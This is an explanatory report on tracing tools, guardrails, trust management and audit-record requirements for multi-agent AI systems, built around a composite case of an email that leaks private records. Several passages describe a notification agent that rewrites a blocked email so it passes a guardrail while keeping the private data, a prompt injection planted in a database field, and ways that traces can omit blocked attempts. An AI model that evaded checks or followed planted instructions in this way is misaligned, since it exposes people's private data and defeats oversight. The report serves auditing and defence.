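# Tracing, guardrails and trust management for multi-agent AI systems: what existing tools cover and where gaps remain

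## What do tracing tools, guardrails and trust management do?

Tracing tools, guardrails and trust management are three kinds of control over AI agents. Tracing tools record the steps that agents take. Guardrails inspect an agent's inputs and outputs, and can block an action before it happens. Trust management determines which agents may do what, and how much people and other agents may rely on them. These controls became more necessary as companies let agents query databases, send messages, issue payments and hand work to one another, because a mistake in any of these can harm people outside the system.

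### Agents, harnesses and delegation

An agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model only takes in and produces text, so it acts by writing a tool call, which is a structured request to run a function, query a database or use an outside service. The software carries out the request and returns the result as text, and the model then writes another tool call or a final answer.

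That surrounding software is the harness. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, define it as all the code that runs between model calls. This code picks tool calls out of the model's output, runs them, assembles the next prompt, condenses the history when it grows too long, and reads and writes memory. The model keeps nothing between calls, so the harness has to resend the past actions, tool descriptions and instructions at every turn, as Anthropic's guide *Agent Harness Design* (2026) explains. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* distinguishes the harness from the environment (the files, browsers and databases in which the agent acts) and from the platform (the commercial or institutional channel through which people get the agent).

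The choice of harness affects results considerably. Shah and Kathrotia cite a comparison in which coding harnesses running the same model differed by up to a factor of 40 in how much text they processed per solved task. The harness also handles every prompt, tool call and result, so investigators may be unable to recover any detail it doesn't save.

A multi-agent system consists of several agents that share a task. Often an orchestrator, which may be an agent or an ordinary program, divides the task and assigns the parts. An agent that receives work also receives some authority. A delegation is a grant of authority from a person or an agent to an agent. Mishra and Sharad (2026) stress in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* that a delegation can outlast any single run. For example, an employee who tells an agent to send the monthly figures to the finance office authorises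 this month's email, next month's email, any retries, and perhaps the work of helper agents that the first agent starts.

Agents can connect to tools through one open standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and to each other through another, A2A. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) reported in August that both would now be under one foundation. MCP gives AI applications a standard way to reach data sources, such as files and databases, and tools, such as search engines. A tool's owner exposes it through an MCP server, and any agent whose harness supports MCP can call it.

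Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025, lets independent agents communicate, including agents from different companies. *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026) describes how an agent publishes an "agent card" that lists what it can do and how to reach it, and how other agents read the card and delegate tasks to that agent.

How much an observer can see of an agent's activity depends on the form of its tool calls and on who owns the agent. The sample request published with the July release of Model Context Protocol (2026) has separate fields for the method, the tool's name, the arguments and the calling application, so intermediary software can read each field and check or log it. Anthropic contrasts such calls with a general command-line tool, which gives the harness only a string of text, in the same format whether the command lists a folder or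 deletes it. Another company's agent may reveal even less. In *MAS-Guard*, Kachuee, Htut and colleagues (2026) call an agent opaque when outsiders can intercept its incoming and outgoing messages but cannot access its internal loop.

### An email that disclosed private records

The following case joins two published scenarios. Kachuee and colleagues describe an application that retrieves department statistics and emails a summary. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, describe an agent whose email passes a human check and still turns out to disclose information that it should not have. Put together, the events run as follows:

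1. An employee asks for department-level statistics and names a recipient for them.
2. The orchestrator delegates the retrieval to a database agent, which has a query tool, and the delivery to a notification agent, which has an email tool.
3. The database agent runs a query and returns the result.
4. The notification agent drafts an email and calls the email tool. A guardrail blocks the call.
5. The notification agent rewrites the email and tries again.
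6. A person approves the second version, and the email goes out.
7. The next day the recipient reports that the email disclosed private records.

Several different faults could explain these events. The database agent may have fetched a row for every employee when department totals would have been enough. Someone may have planted an instruction in a database field, and the agent that read the result may have followed it. This attack is called prompt injection, and it is the one Kachuee and colleagues consider in their version. The rewrite may have removed the wording that triggered the guardrail but kept the data. Or the approver may have read the covering text without opening the attachment. The remedy and the person who should be held responsible for the email differ in each case.

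### The three kinds of tool at work

A tracing tool would record the run as it happened. The *Observability primer* from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project whose tracing formats many companies use, defines a span as a single unit of work and a trace as the path of one request through all the services that handle it. Here the employee's request would be the first span, and the spans beneath it would record the handover to the database agent, the query, the blocked call and the successful one, each with its times and some descriptive attributes. An engineer who opened the trace after the complaint might notice that the query had returned one row per employee. The trace would not have stopped the email, though, and whether it included the email's text would depend on how the company had set up its tracing.

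The guardrail acts before harm occurs. In the system of Kachuee and colleagues, a check can allow the event, send the agent feedback so that it can correct itself, pause until the user confirms, or block the event. The guardrail blocked the notification agent's first email and paused the second for confirmation. Some checks are plain code, such as a rule that the database agent may never contact the email service directly. Others need a language model to judge what a text means, such as whether a summary reveals personal details, and a rewritten text can get past such a check. A check that receives only the second draft also can't take into account that an earlier version failed. This is one reason to give it the preceding events as well, as Kachuee and colleagues do.

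Trust management mostly happens before and between runs. In *TRiSM for Agentic AI*, Raza, Sapkota and colleagues (2025) distinguish trust, a user's willingness to rely on a system, from trustworthiness, whether the system behaves safely, fairly and predictably enough to deserve it. Permission rules are one way to keep users from trusting a system more than it deserves. The company could let the database agent read departmental totals but not personnel rows, and let the notification agent write only to people the employee had named. Kachuee and colleagues put such rules in agent charters, written descriptions of each agent's role and limits. After the complaint, the company might also withdraw the notification agent's access to the email tool until someone had found the fault.

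A limit on the database agent would have had an advantage over the guardrail, because private rows that never leave the database cannot end up in an email, however the agent words it. But the two kinds of tool overlap, since a guardrail often enforces the rule that trust management sets. The term can also cover much more than permissions. Raza and colleagues include explainability, running models over their lifetime, security, privacy and governance under "trust, risk and security management".

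### Observability, monitoring, auditing, auditability and accountability

Writers on agents use five neighbouring words for what such tools provide, and it helps to keep them apart.

| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Observability | The property of a system whose signals let people work out what is happening inside it, including problems that nobody foresaw | An engineer works out from the trace, without adding new code, why the query returned individual records. |
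| Monitoring | A watch for conditions that someone has defined in advance | The operations team gets an alert if the notification agent sends a hundred emails in an hour, and none for a single email with the wrong contents. |
| Auditing | The process of reconstructing what happened, checking it against policy and assigning responsibility | A reviewer pieces together the two drafts and the approval and compares them with the company's data rules. |
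| Auditability | The property of a system whose records suffice for such a judgement | The records include the blocked draft and the exact text that the approver saw, so the reviewer can reach a verdict. |
| Accountability | The ability to determine whether the system complied with policy and who answers for a violation | The company establishes that the email broke its rules and that the fault lay with the team that opened the personnel records to the database agent. |

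The concept of observability comes from Rudolf Kálmán's work in control theory. O'Reilly's *What Is Observability?* adapts it to software, where it means that engineers can understand any state of a system, even one they have never seen before, by querying it from outside. The table's distinction between monitoring and observability follows Palo Alto Networks, a security company, which associates monitoring with known conditions and observability with unfamiliar ones.

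The other three definitions come from Nian and colleagues, who treat accountability as the goal, auditability as the property that makes it possible and auditing as the work itself. They set five conditions for a sound audit and argue that observability does not meet them. A dashboard can show every prompt and tool name but omit the approvals, the caller's identity and the kind of data involved. Anyone can add these fields to a span, which would answer part of the objection, but it would not stop someone from editing the record after a complaint.

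Nian and colleagues also argue that a blocked action still needs an explanation, an allowed action still needs a trace, and a human override needs a record of where it came from. The email case has all three in one short run. They make this argument in response to the view that blocking harmful actions matters more than examining them later.

Their central claim, that no agent system can be accountable without auditability, is close to true by definition, given what they mean by accountability. It is less certain if the word has its everyday meaning, because a regulator might penalise the company for the disclosure without ever learning which agent caused it. The company would still need adequate records to find and repair the fault, and to be fair to the person who pressed "approve".

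### Separate histories, separate records

Tracing began as a way to debug large websites. *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues, 2010) describes the system Google built because a single web search could involve thousands of machines and many services, each run by a different team. An engineer could see that a search was slow without knowing which service caused the delay. Dapper attached an identifier to each traced request and passed it from service to service, so that engineers could later reconstruct the request's path.

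Two of Dapper's design choices suited that purpose but make it less useful to an investigator. To save computing power, Dapper recorded only a fraction of requests, and its builders found that one in thousands was enough for many common uses. A slow service will probably be slow again and show up in a later sample, but the email was sent only once, so sampling at that rate would probably miss it. Dapper also left out the contents of messages by default, for privacy, although developers could choose to add their own data. By default, such a trace would show a call to the email service but not what the email said. Google found some unplanned security uses, such as checking that applications used the proper authentication and encryption. Newer platforms for tracing agents, such as LangSmith and Langfuse, often let developers inspect prompts and contents. According to Mishra and Sharad, however,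 they remain debugging tools and typically cover a single application.

Guardrails grew out of content moderation and computer security. Llama Guard, a 2023 model that Nian and colleagues list among runtime defences, screens users' messages to a chatbot and the chatbot's replies. Once models could retrieve documents and call tools, researchers showed that a retrieved document could carry an attacker's instructions, and separate defences followed for different threats. Some detect planted instructions, some examine tool calls, and others restrict where sensitive data may flow. Kachuee and colleagues find these safeguards fragmented, with most built around one agent and many around one kind of failure. A guardrail needs its evidence only until it reaches a decision. Nian and colleagues found that two guardrails, AgentSpec and AGrail, hold the history of a run in memory and save no lasting audit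 record.

Trust management draws on access control, which determines which accounts may open which resources, and on reputation systems, which rate a seller or a server by its past conduct. These typically produce permissions and ratings, which don't describe the steps of a task. Mishra and Sharad point out that even with flawless access control, a company still needs to know what an agent did with the authority it had.

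In the email case, the evidence would be in several places. The trace would be in the developers' tracing system, the reason for the block in the guardrail's log if it kept one, the approval perhaps in a chat message, and the database agent's permissions in a settings file. The email service would have its own log, in its own format, listing the notification agent's account as the sender. Approvals are especially easy to lose. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study that replayed existing agent logs through a policy-checking program and found that the logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps.

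The connecting standards do not fill the gap either. The July 2026 version of MCP dropped the protocol's session identifier, which had marked calls as belonging together, and deprecated its built-in logging, so the harness and the company's other software have to link one call to the next. Without a shared identifier, an investigator has to match records by time, which Mishra and Sharad warn fails when runs overlap or agents retry. If two employees had asked for statistics in the same few minutes, the investigator might not be able to tell from the times alone which query had supplied the data in which email.

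## What must a record show before anyone can judge an agent's action?

How much a record must contain depends on what the investigator needs to conclude. For example, a record might show that an email was sent, when, and who approved it, but not which query supplied its data. That might be enough to establish that the company broke a rule, but not who should be held responsible. Nian and colleagues list the parts of a complete audit verdict and derive one condition on the record from each part.

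### The five parts of a verdict

The verdict is a tuple, which is an ordered list of entries:

V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

| Entry | What it contains | Condition on the record | A complete entry in the email case |
|---|---|---|---|
| s | The action under examination | Action recoverability | The notification agent sent this text and this attachment to this address. |
| c | The context in which the action took place | Lifecycle coverage | It was a second attempt, after a block and an approval. |
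| ν | "Comply" or "violate", under a stated policy | Policy checkability | It violated the rule that personnel records may not leave the company. |
| r | The responsible component, or the responsibility chain | Responsibility attribution | The chain runs from the email tool through the notification agent and the orchestrator to the employee, and includes the approver. |
| σ | The protection on the record | Evidence integrity | The entries carry digital signatures that an outsider can check. |

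An action here is anything that could be relevant to a policy, such as a tool call, a file operation, a database query, an approval or a delegation. The record doesn't have to include the model's internal state, so the verdict covers what the agent did but not why the model produced that action.

The verdict also depends on the policy. The same email could comply with a rule about approvals but violate one about personnel data. Nian and colleagues therefore define auditability relative to a particular set of policies and to minimum scores that each company chooses. A company that adopts a new rule next year may find that its old records don't contain enough information to tell whether anyone broke it.

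### How each condition can fail while the others hold

Suppose the company in the email case has a single rule, that a manager must approve every email the notification agent sends.

Action recoverability fails if the log records the database query but omits its arguments and the rows it returned. An auditor can still check the approval, follow the chain of delegation and verify the signatures, but can't tell whether the query returned departmental totals or a row for every employee.

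A log with poor lifecycle coverage leaves out what happened between the actions. It might contain the query, the approval and the final email in full, but not the first draft or the guardrail's decision to block it. The auditor then can't distinguish an ordinary run from an attempt to get around a policy check. Nian and colleagues find that current traces rarely represent retries, fallbacks, approvals and handoffs as identifiable phases. They also note that when a log has no entry for a blocked draft, their measure of coverage can't show whether the guardrail blocked nothing or nobody recorded the block. They regard this as an open problem, though explicit markers at the start and end of each phase might help.

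A record can be complete in both respects and still lack policy checkability. If the approval entry gives the approver's name but not her position, a program checking the log can't determine whether a manager approved the email.

Responsibility attribution fails if the log identifies the notification agent as the sender but doesn't link its task to the orchestrator or to the employee who made the request. The auditor can judge the action but can't trace it beyond the agent that carried it out. Even a full chain from the employee to that agent may be too simple when several agents shape one result. Here the database agent supplied the rows and the notification agent wrote the text, so the auditor would need to trace how each influenced the result.

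Finally, all of this information might be in an ordinary database table that any engineer on the team can edit. The entries may well be accurate, but an outsider could not tell whether someone had removed the blocked draft after the complaint, so the record would lack evidence integrity.

Whether the conditions fail separately depends partly on the company's rules. If the company also prohibited emails containing personnel rows, nobody could check that rule without the missing query results, so action recoverability and policy checkability would fail together. Nian and colleagues allow for this, since in their account policy checks depend on recoverable actions and phases, and the four conditions other than integrity all depend on integrity.

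### When the record cannot decide

A policy check has three possible outcomes, although its verdict can only be "comply" or "violate". The third is that the policy is undecidable from the record, which Nian and colleagues write as ⊥. This happens when the record omits something the policy depends on. If a log never stores approvals, a missing approval entry for the email provides no evidence either way about whether someone approved it.

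Their proposition makes this precise. Take a policy π. Let F be the set of fields needed to decide it, and let S be the steps in the run whose entries could supply those fields, with at least one step in S. Then:

If some field in F is missing from the recorded entries for every step in S, then π(record) = ⊥.

Deciding π requires every field in F to appear somewhere in the entries for the steps in S. By assumption, at least one field is missing, so those entries are not enough to decide π.

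The fields can be spread over several entries. For the rule that a manager must approve each email before it goes out, F might contain the approver's position, the time of the approval, the time of sending, and an identifier that ties the approval to a particular draft. The email tool's entry could supply the time of sending, and the approval's entry could supply the rest. If the approval form has no field for the approver's position, the rule is undecidable for every email in the log, and recording more events in the same format wouldn't help. A log without timestamps couldn't show whether an email went out within an hour of its approval.

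Nian and colleagues concede that this is not a deep result, and it follows almost directly from the definition of a needed field. The definition also implies that an incomplete record can sometimes prove a violation in cases where it could never prove compliance. Suppose a rule requires both a manager's approval and a recipient inside the company. An email to an outside address violates that rule whoever approved it, so an auditor can reach "violate" without knowing the approver's position. To reach "comply" for any email, the auditor would need to know that position.

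Undecidable cases also make compliance reports harder to interpret. If a company checks 1,000 emails and reports no violations, all 1,000 may have complied or all 1,000 may have been undecidable. The company could count undecidable cases as violations, which would give its developers a reason to add the missing field. However, some of the emails counted as violations might actually have complied.

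Outside evidence can sometimes fill a gap in the record. For example, an investigator might look up an approver's position in a staff directory. But later analysis can't recover information that is missing from every entry and left no trace in other surviving material.

### Four levels of evidence integrity

Nian and colleagues rank the protection on a record on a scale from 0 to 3:

- **Level 0 (none):** someone can change an entry without anyone being able to detect it.
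- **Level 1 (append-only):** nobody can delete or reorder entries, but no cryptography binds the individual entries.
- **Level 2 (hash-chained):** cryptographic fingerprints link the entries, so a change to one entry breaks the links that follow it.
- **Level 3 (signed):** digital signatures cover single entries or batches, so a third party can verify the record without relying on the system that produced it.

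Among the earlier approaches they compared, only two had any tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records.

The protection has to be in place when the harness writes the entry. If the company signed its email log after the complaint, the signature would reveal later changes but not edits made before signing. Even level 3 doesn't guarantee that a record is true or complete. If the harness never recorded the blocked draft, or recorded the wrong recipient, the signatures would still be valid.

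### Whether five conditions are enough

Nian and colleagues argue that five conditions are enough, because the verdict has five entries and each requires exactly one. Of the possible additions they consider, they place timeliness under policy checkability, where they measure the delay between a violation and the moment the record shows it. They place ease of interpretation largely under action recoverability. They argue that privacy limits how a company may collect and keep evidence but isn't part of auditability. They offer no formal proof that the list is complete, and they accept that robots, or agents under real-time safety constraints, might need further conditions.

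The argument is only as good as the choice of the five entries, and its treatment of timeliness is not entirely convincing. The formal test of whether a system is auditable leaves out the detection delay, which the paper treats as a diagnostic measure, so a system that revealed a violation five years late could pass.

Access to the record is probably a better candidate for a sixth condition, because none of the five depends on whether an auditor can obtain the record. A company could keep a complete, signed record and refuse to show it to anyone. Nian and colleagues do describe an auditable system as one that preserves and exposes evidence, and they cite Abeba Birhane and colleagues (2024) on the structural barriers that can deny auditors access and resources.

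The framework also covers only structural policies, which are rules that a program can check against recorded fields, such as "This tool requires prior approval." It doesn't cover rules like "The agent should not disclose information that could identify the customer", because someone has to judge what a text reveals. The complaint in the email case also depends on such a judgment. The company could use a structural rule instead, such as a ban on any email that follows access to personnel rows unless the data has first been through an anonymising step. However, the rule and the judgment would sometimes disagree. An agent that read the rows and emailed only the totals would break the rule without disclosing anything private. An agent that emailed private details from an old file without the right label would comply with the rule.

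Privacy may be harder to treat as an outside constraint than the framework suggests. To make the email case fully recoverable, the log would have to contain the query results, both drafts and the attachment, so it would hold a second copy of the private records the company should have protected. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that full records can conflict with data minimisation, the principle in European data protection law that organisations should hold no more personal data than they need. They mention selective recording, redaction, restricted access and cryptographic commitments, which let someone verify a text later without storing it openly in the log. They don't establish which would leave enough detail for an audit.

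They also haven't used all five entries to reach a verdict in a complete audit of a deployed system. For comparing tools, though, it matters more that the conditions are necessary than that they are sufficient. Records that can't meet one of the five can't support a full verdict on their own, whether or not someone later finds a sixth.

### Would better-aligned models make auditing less important?

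One objection is that auditing will matter less as models become better aligned with people's intentions. If agents rarely did anything harmful, investigators would have little to examine.

Nian and colleagues reply that many failures come from the deployment rather than the model. An outside service changes its behaviour, someone updates a tool, a person approves the wrong thing, or several agents interact badly. In the email case, a better-aligned model might have asked only for totals, or removed the private rows after the guardrail blocked the first draft, but it could not have made the approver open the attachment.

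They also draw on *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) by Shawn Li and Yue Zhao, who is one of their co-authors. That paper argues that an agent's action is harmful when it uses authority that the user didn't grant. The text the model receives doesn't show whether an action would do this, so training models to refuse harmful requests transfers poorly to agents. For example, an employee's request to email some statistics looks harmless whether or not the employee is allowed to share them.

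This reply shows that alignment can't replace records, but it doesn't quite show that records will remain as important as they are now. A company with a hundredth of the incidents might reasonably spend less on investigating them. But when a failure is rare, engineers can't wait for it to happen again, so the record of the one occurrence becomes more valuable. A company also needs some record of what its agents did to know that incidents have become rarer.

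### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets minimum logging requirements for high-risk systems. These are systems with a sensitive purpose listed in Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, and certain systems connected with the regulated products in Annex I. An agent that only emails departmental statistics would probably fall into neither group, so the requirements would not apply to it.

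Under the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must technically allow the automatic recording of events over its lifetime. The logs must make the system traceable to a degree that suits its purpose, and they must record events relevant to three tasks:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification
- monitoring the system after it has gone on the market
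- monitoring its operation in use

The last task falls to the deployer, the person or organisation that uses the system under its own authority. The provider develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name. A company that builds agents for its own staff could be both.

Article 12 specifies what a log must contain for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification. That log must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

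BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, a company's draft compliance guide, summarises Articles 19 and 26 as requiring providers to keep the logs under their control and deployers to keep logs for at least six months. Six months would be long enough for a complaint that arrives the next day, but perhaps not for a disclosure that the affected employees discover a year later. The guide also presents the biometric list as a minimum for high-risk systems in general, which the wording of Article 12 doesn't support.

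None of these logging duties applies yet. The Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. It did so because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The amendments did not change the wording of Articles 12, 19 and 26.

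Systems already on the market on those dates remain exempt until their design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. This exemption may be hard to apply to agents. A company might replace an agent's model, instructions or tools several times a year, and it isn't obvious which changes would count as significant.

The amendments also gave the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor for AI, the power to order companies to provide access to their systems and to retain any data and documents needed to assess compliance. This power covers the systems that the AI Office supervises, mainly those whose model and application come from the same company and those built into very large online platforms or search engines. An order could stop a company from deleting a log but could not recover information that nobody had recorded.

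The amendments include "agentic AI" in a list of technologies for which assessment bodies can seek designation, but Article 12 has no rule specific to agents.

### The unfinished logging standards

Technical standards will have to supply much of the detail. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a system following a harmonised European standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements.

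ISO/IEC 24970 is the draft international standard on logging. It describes common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events in AI systems, for use alongside a risk management system (StandICT.eu, *Artificial intelligence*). Voting on the draft ran from November 2025 to February 2026 (ISO/IEC, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025). The text had reached the final-draft stage by June 2026 (Smith, *Two standards, one architecture*, 2026), and StandICT.eu also lists it at that stage. iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* gives June 2027 as the European publication date, which would leave providers of Annex III systems less than six months before their duties begin.

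A second draft, prEN 18229-1, adapts the international work to the AI Act. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) incorporates some or all of ISO/IEC 24970 into its own requirements by reference. Its table of contents lists clauses on choosing which events to log, continually reassessing that choice, storage and retention, and "log protection, life cycle coverage and privacy". ISS's *naSRPS EN 18229-1:2026* (2026), the Serbian standards institute's entry for the draft, lists a consultation that opened on 28 May 2026 and was due to close on 27 July. A harmonised standard on quality management has applied since 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, but it does not cover logging.

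### Which of the five conditions the law covers

The Act goes furthest in making actions recoverable, because it requires systems to record events automatically. But outside biometric identification, it doesn't specify which fields an entry must contain. A log could record that an agent sent an email but omit the text, and the provider could argue that this was enough for the system's purpose.

Nian and colleagues use "lifecycle coverage" to mean coverage of the phases of a single run, whereas the Act's phrase "over the lifetime of the system" refers to the years in which a system is in service. Article 12 doesn't mention retries, blocked attempts or handoffs, so a log has to include them only if they are relevant to one of the three monitoring tasks.

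*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* takes a stricter view, arguing that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are insufficient under Article 12 for high-risk work that people and AI share, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. This is a persuasive account of what investigators need, since they would want to know, for example, if an approver never opened the attachment. The paper's legal interpretation is less certain, because Article 12 requires only the traceability that suits the system's purpose.

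The Act leaves policy checkability largely open. Logs must help people notice risks, but Article 12 does not require the fields needed to decide whether an agent followed a particular rule. It covers responsibility attribution even less. The only people it requires logs to identify are those who verified a biometric match, and it does not require a record of the chain from an agent back to the person who delegated the task.

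Article 12 also sets no level of evidence integrity. On its face, it would allow a level 0 log, which the deployer could keep for the required six months and edit at any time. The Act's cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 might cover some tampering, and the log protection clause in the European draft standard may eventually cover more.

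## What do tracing tools record?

A trace of an agent system usually shows which agents and tools ran, in what order and for how long. The AI Act lets the provider choose most of what else the trace contains, so a product's default settings may determine what an investigator can learn.

### How software makes a trace

Instrumentation is code that records what a program does while it runs. Developers of agents usually put it in the harness, because every model call and tool call passes through there. AlSayyad, Huang and Pal (2026), in *AgentTrace*, describe a Python package that does this without changes to the agent's own code. It replaces each of the agent's public functions with a wrapper. When the harness calls the function that sends an email, the wrapper takes these steps:

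1. It creates an identifier for the new span and attaches the trace identifier that the whole run shares.
2. It records a start event with the function's name, the time and a summary of the arguments.
3. It runs the original function.
4. It records a completion event with the duration and a summary of the result. If the function failed, it records the error instead and passes the error on to the harness.

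Each span except the first also stores the identifier of its parent, the span that started it. Tracing software uses these links to arrange the spans as a tree.

If the notification agent runs on another machine, the orchestrator's harness has to send the trace identifier and its own span identifier with the request, which is called context propagation. The harness usually puts the identifiers in a header, which the receiving software reads before it starts its first span. If the software ignores the header, it starts a new trace, and the investigator has two unlinked trees. Another company's agent may return its answer without any spans, and the trace then contains only the outer request and the time it took.

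The instrumentation then exports finished spans, usually in batches, to a store where engineers can search them. AgentTrace also writes many of its events to a local file, which it falls back on if the remote store is unavailable. A failure to record never stops the agent. This makes sense for debugging, since a broken log shouldn't bring down a working service, but it also means an agent can send an email without leaving a record. For a few consequential tools, a company might prefer the harness to block each call until it has saved the entry.

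Wrappers also miss whatever happens outside the functions they surround. If an agent runs a command that starts another program, the wrapper records the command but not what the program does. AlSayyad and colleagues discuss one alternative, AgentSight, which records events in the operating system's kernel and matches them to the agent's prompts. This could reveal activity that bypasses the harness, but the paper argues that such records show little about what the agent was trying to achieve.

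### The email case as a trace

With default settings, the email case might produce a trace like the one below. The times are invented, and the table leaves out the spans for individual model calls.

| Span | Parent | Name | Start | Duration | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | invoke_agent orchestrator | 10:02:00 | 4 min 52 s | Completed |
| 2 | 1 | invoke_agent database_agent | 10:02:03 | 9 s | Completed |
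| 3 | 2 | execute_tool run_query | 10:02:07 | 1 s | Completed |
| 4 | 1 | invoke_agent notification_agent | 10:02:14 | 4 min 35 s | Completed |
| 5 | 4 | execute_tool send_email | 10:02:20 | 0.1 s | Error |
| 6 | 4 | execute_tool send_email | 10:02:31 | 4 min 12 s | Completed |

An engineer could tell from this that the system ran one query and tried twice to send an email, but not what the query returned, what either email contained or who received the second one. The only sign of the approval is that span 6 lasted more than four minutes, which a slow mail server could also explain.

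Span 5 might not exist. If the guardrail checks a call before the harness reaches the wrapped function, the wrapper never runs for a blocked call. The trace would then contain a single successful email and look like an ordinary run.

The tree also doesn't show where the email's contents came from, because the query and the email are in separate branches. Nian and colleagues, citing work by Yue Zhao, note that a trace records what each step did but not what it relied on. If the trace included the contents, the engineer could compare the query's rows with those in the attachment. With only names and times, she could guess that the query supplied the data, since it ran first.

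### The OpenTelemetry conventions for generative AI

Semantic conventions are agreed names and meanings for the fields in a span, which let the same software read traces from many sources. Without them, one product might store a tool's name under "tool" and another under "function". Agents are harder to standardise than ordinary web services. Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026) points out that prompts are large blocks of text and that tool-call parameters have a different structure every time.

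OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines one span for creating an agent, which mostly applies to agents on a remote service, and another for invoking an agent. Its companion document, *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, defines the span for executing a tool. Every field has a requirement level. A required field must always be present, and a conditionally required field must be present when a stated condition holds, such as when the application has named the agent. Instrumentation should normally include recommended fields, but includes opt-in fields only if the user turns them on.

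| Span | Required | Conditionally required (examples) | Recommended (examples) | Opt-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| create_agent | Operation, provider | Agent's name, identifier and version; model; type of error | Server address | System instructions |
| invoke_agent | Operation, provider | The same fields, plus identifiers for the conversation and the data source | Token counts, model settings, the reason the model stopped | Input and output messages, system instructions, tool definitions |
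| execute_tool | Operation | Type of error | Tool's name, type and description; identifier of the call | Arguments, result |

A tool span can therefore meet the requirements by recording only the operation name "execute_tool", since even the tool's name is only recommended. The email's recipient, text and attachment would all be arguments, which are opt-in, so a default trace of the email case would follow the conventions but fail the condition of action recoverability.

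OpenTelemetry has reasons for leaving contents out. Prompts and outputs are often sensitive and large, so they raise storage costs, may fall under privacy rules, and may need tighter access controls than ordinary operational data. It offers developers three options:

- record no instructions, inputs or outputs, which is the default
- record them in the spans, which suits testing, or production systems whose trace storage meets the privacy rules
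- put them in a separate store and record a reference in the span, which OpenTelemetry recommends for production systems that handle sensitive or bulky data

The separate store would suit the email case. Engineers could look through traces every day, while only an investigator could open the drafts and the personnel rows. But the conventions don't yet define how to write the reference and only include a to-do note for it. A company would also have to give both stores the same retention period, or the reference might point to contents that no longer exist.

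The code that uploads the contents should run whether or not the sampling rule keeps the span, so a company could store a small share of its traces and still keep every message. It would have to save the trace and span identifiers with each message, because otherwise nobody could tell which agent had sent a message whose span was not kept.

The same code may change the contents before storing them, for example by removing names, and instrumentation may let users shorten long messages. Redaction reduces the harm that a second copy of private data could do. However, none of the published fields marks a message as shortened or altered, so an investigator might mistake part of an email for the whole.

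Recording the messages also makes it possible to check whether the harness, or a guardrail within it, changed a tool call, by comparing the messages with the tool span. The messages contain each call as the model wrote it, while the tool span contains the arguments that the harness used.

### Fields for approvals, authority, policy and integrity

OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* lists 50 current fields for generative AI. Twelve describe the settings of a request to a model, and five count tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. None is designed to record approvals, policy decisions or who authorised an action, or to protect the record itself. Some existing fields could serve as partial substitutes.

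| What the investigator needs | Closest existing field | Why it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| An approval | The tool call's identifier | It identifies the call, so an approval stored elsewhere could refer to it, but the trace itself has no approver or decision. |
| The authorising person | The conversation's identifier | It groups related messages without showing on whose authority the agent acted. |
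| A policy decision | An evaluation label such as "pass" or "fail" | It describes an evaluator's score for a response, not a rule's verdict on an action. |
| Evidence integrity | None | Identifiers link spans together but don't reveal whether someone has edited them. |

Developers can add their own fields, and OpenTelemetry may have added official ones since it moved the list elsewhere. Custom fields help the company that invents them, but an outside auditor has to learn what they mean. TinyFish, an AI company, argues in its newsletter that the conventions are designed for readers who have access to the traces and are looking for bugs. Auditors and compliance teams also need authorisation records, approval evidence and proof that a policy was in force.

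Several projects have begun to add policy decisions to traces. Microsoft's tracing library for agents includes a span for guardrails, which should sit beneath the operation that the guardrail protects. The span can include the decision, the guardrail's name, the risks found and, optionally, a reason and details of a human user. Recording the checked text is opt-in. In the email case, a guardrail span beneath the first attempt could show "deny" and state that a data rule had blocked the email.

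The decision recorded in the library's spans might mislead an investigator, because a developer supplies it when the span starts and can update it when the check is complete. In Microsoft's example, the decision starts as "allow" and later changes to "deny". If a guardrail following this pattern crashed halfway through, the span might still show "allow" for an email that the guardrail hadn't finished checking.

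*GUARDRAIL Spans*, a guide for Arize's tracing platform Phoenix, describes a similar type of span for content moderation and checks on personal data. The span's only required field is the label "GUARDRAIL". The checked content and the result are often included but optional, so a valid span might show that a check took place without showing its outcome.

Kube Agentic Networking, a group within the Kubernetes project for running software across many machines, proposes a more specific record. The software would write a span for each authorisation or guardrail check, naming the deciding rule and the action taken, "allow" or "deny". Spans for rules that did not affect the outcome would be optional. The group suggests adding its fields to an OpenTelemetry registry.

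Naming the rule helps with policy checkability because a reviewer can look up what the rule required, but it doesn't show who approved the email. Unless the company also records the manager's decision, an "allow" entry could look the same whether the guardrail let the email through automatically or waited for a manager.

### A standard that is still changing

In April 2026, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* still had the status "Development", so the names and meanings of fields could change. OpenTelemetry's *Moved* confirms that the conventions now have their own repository but doesn't date the move. TrueFoundry, which sells software that routes calls to AI models, dates it to June 2026 and reports that the new repository had no official release by 21 August.

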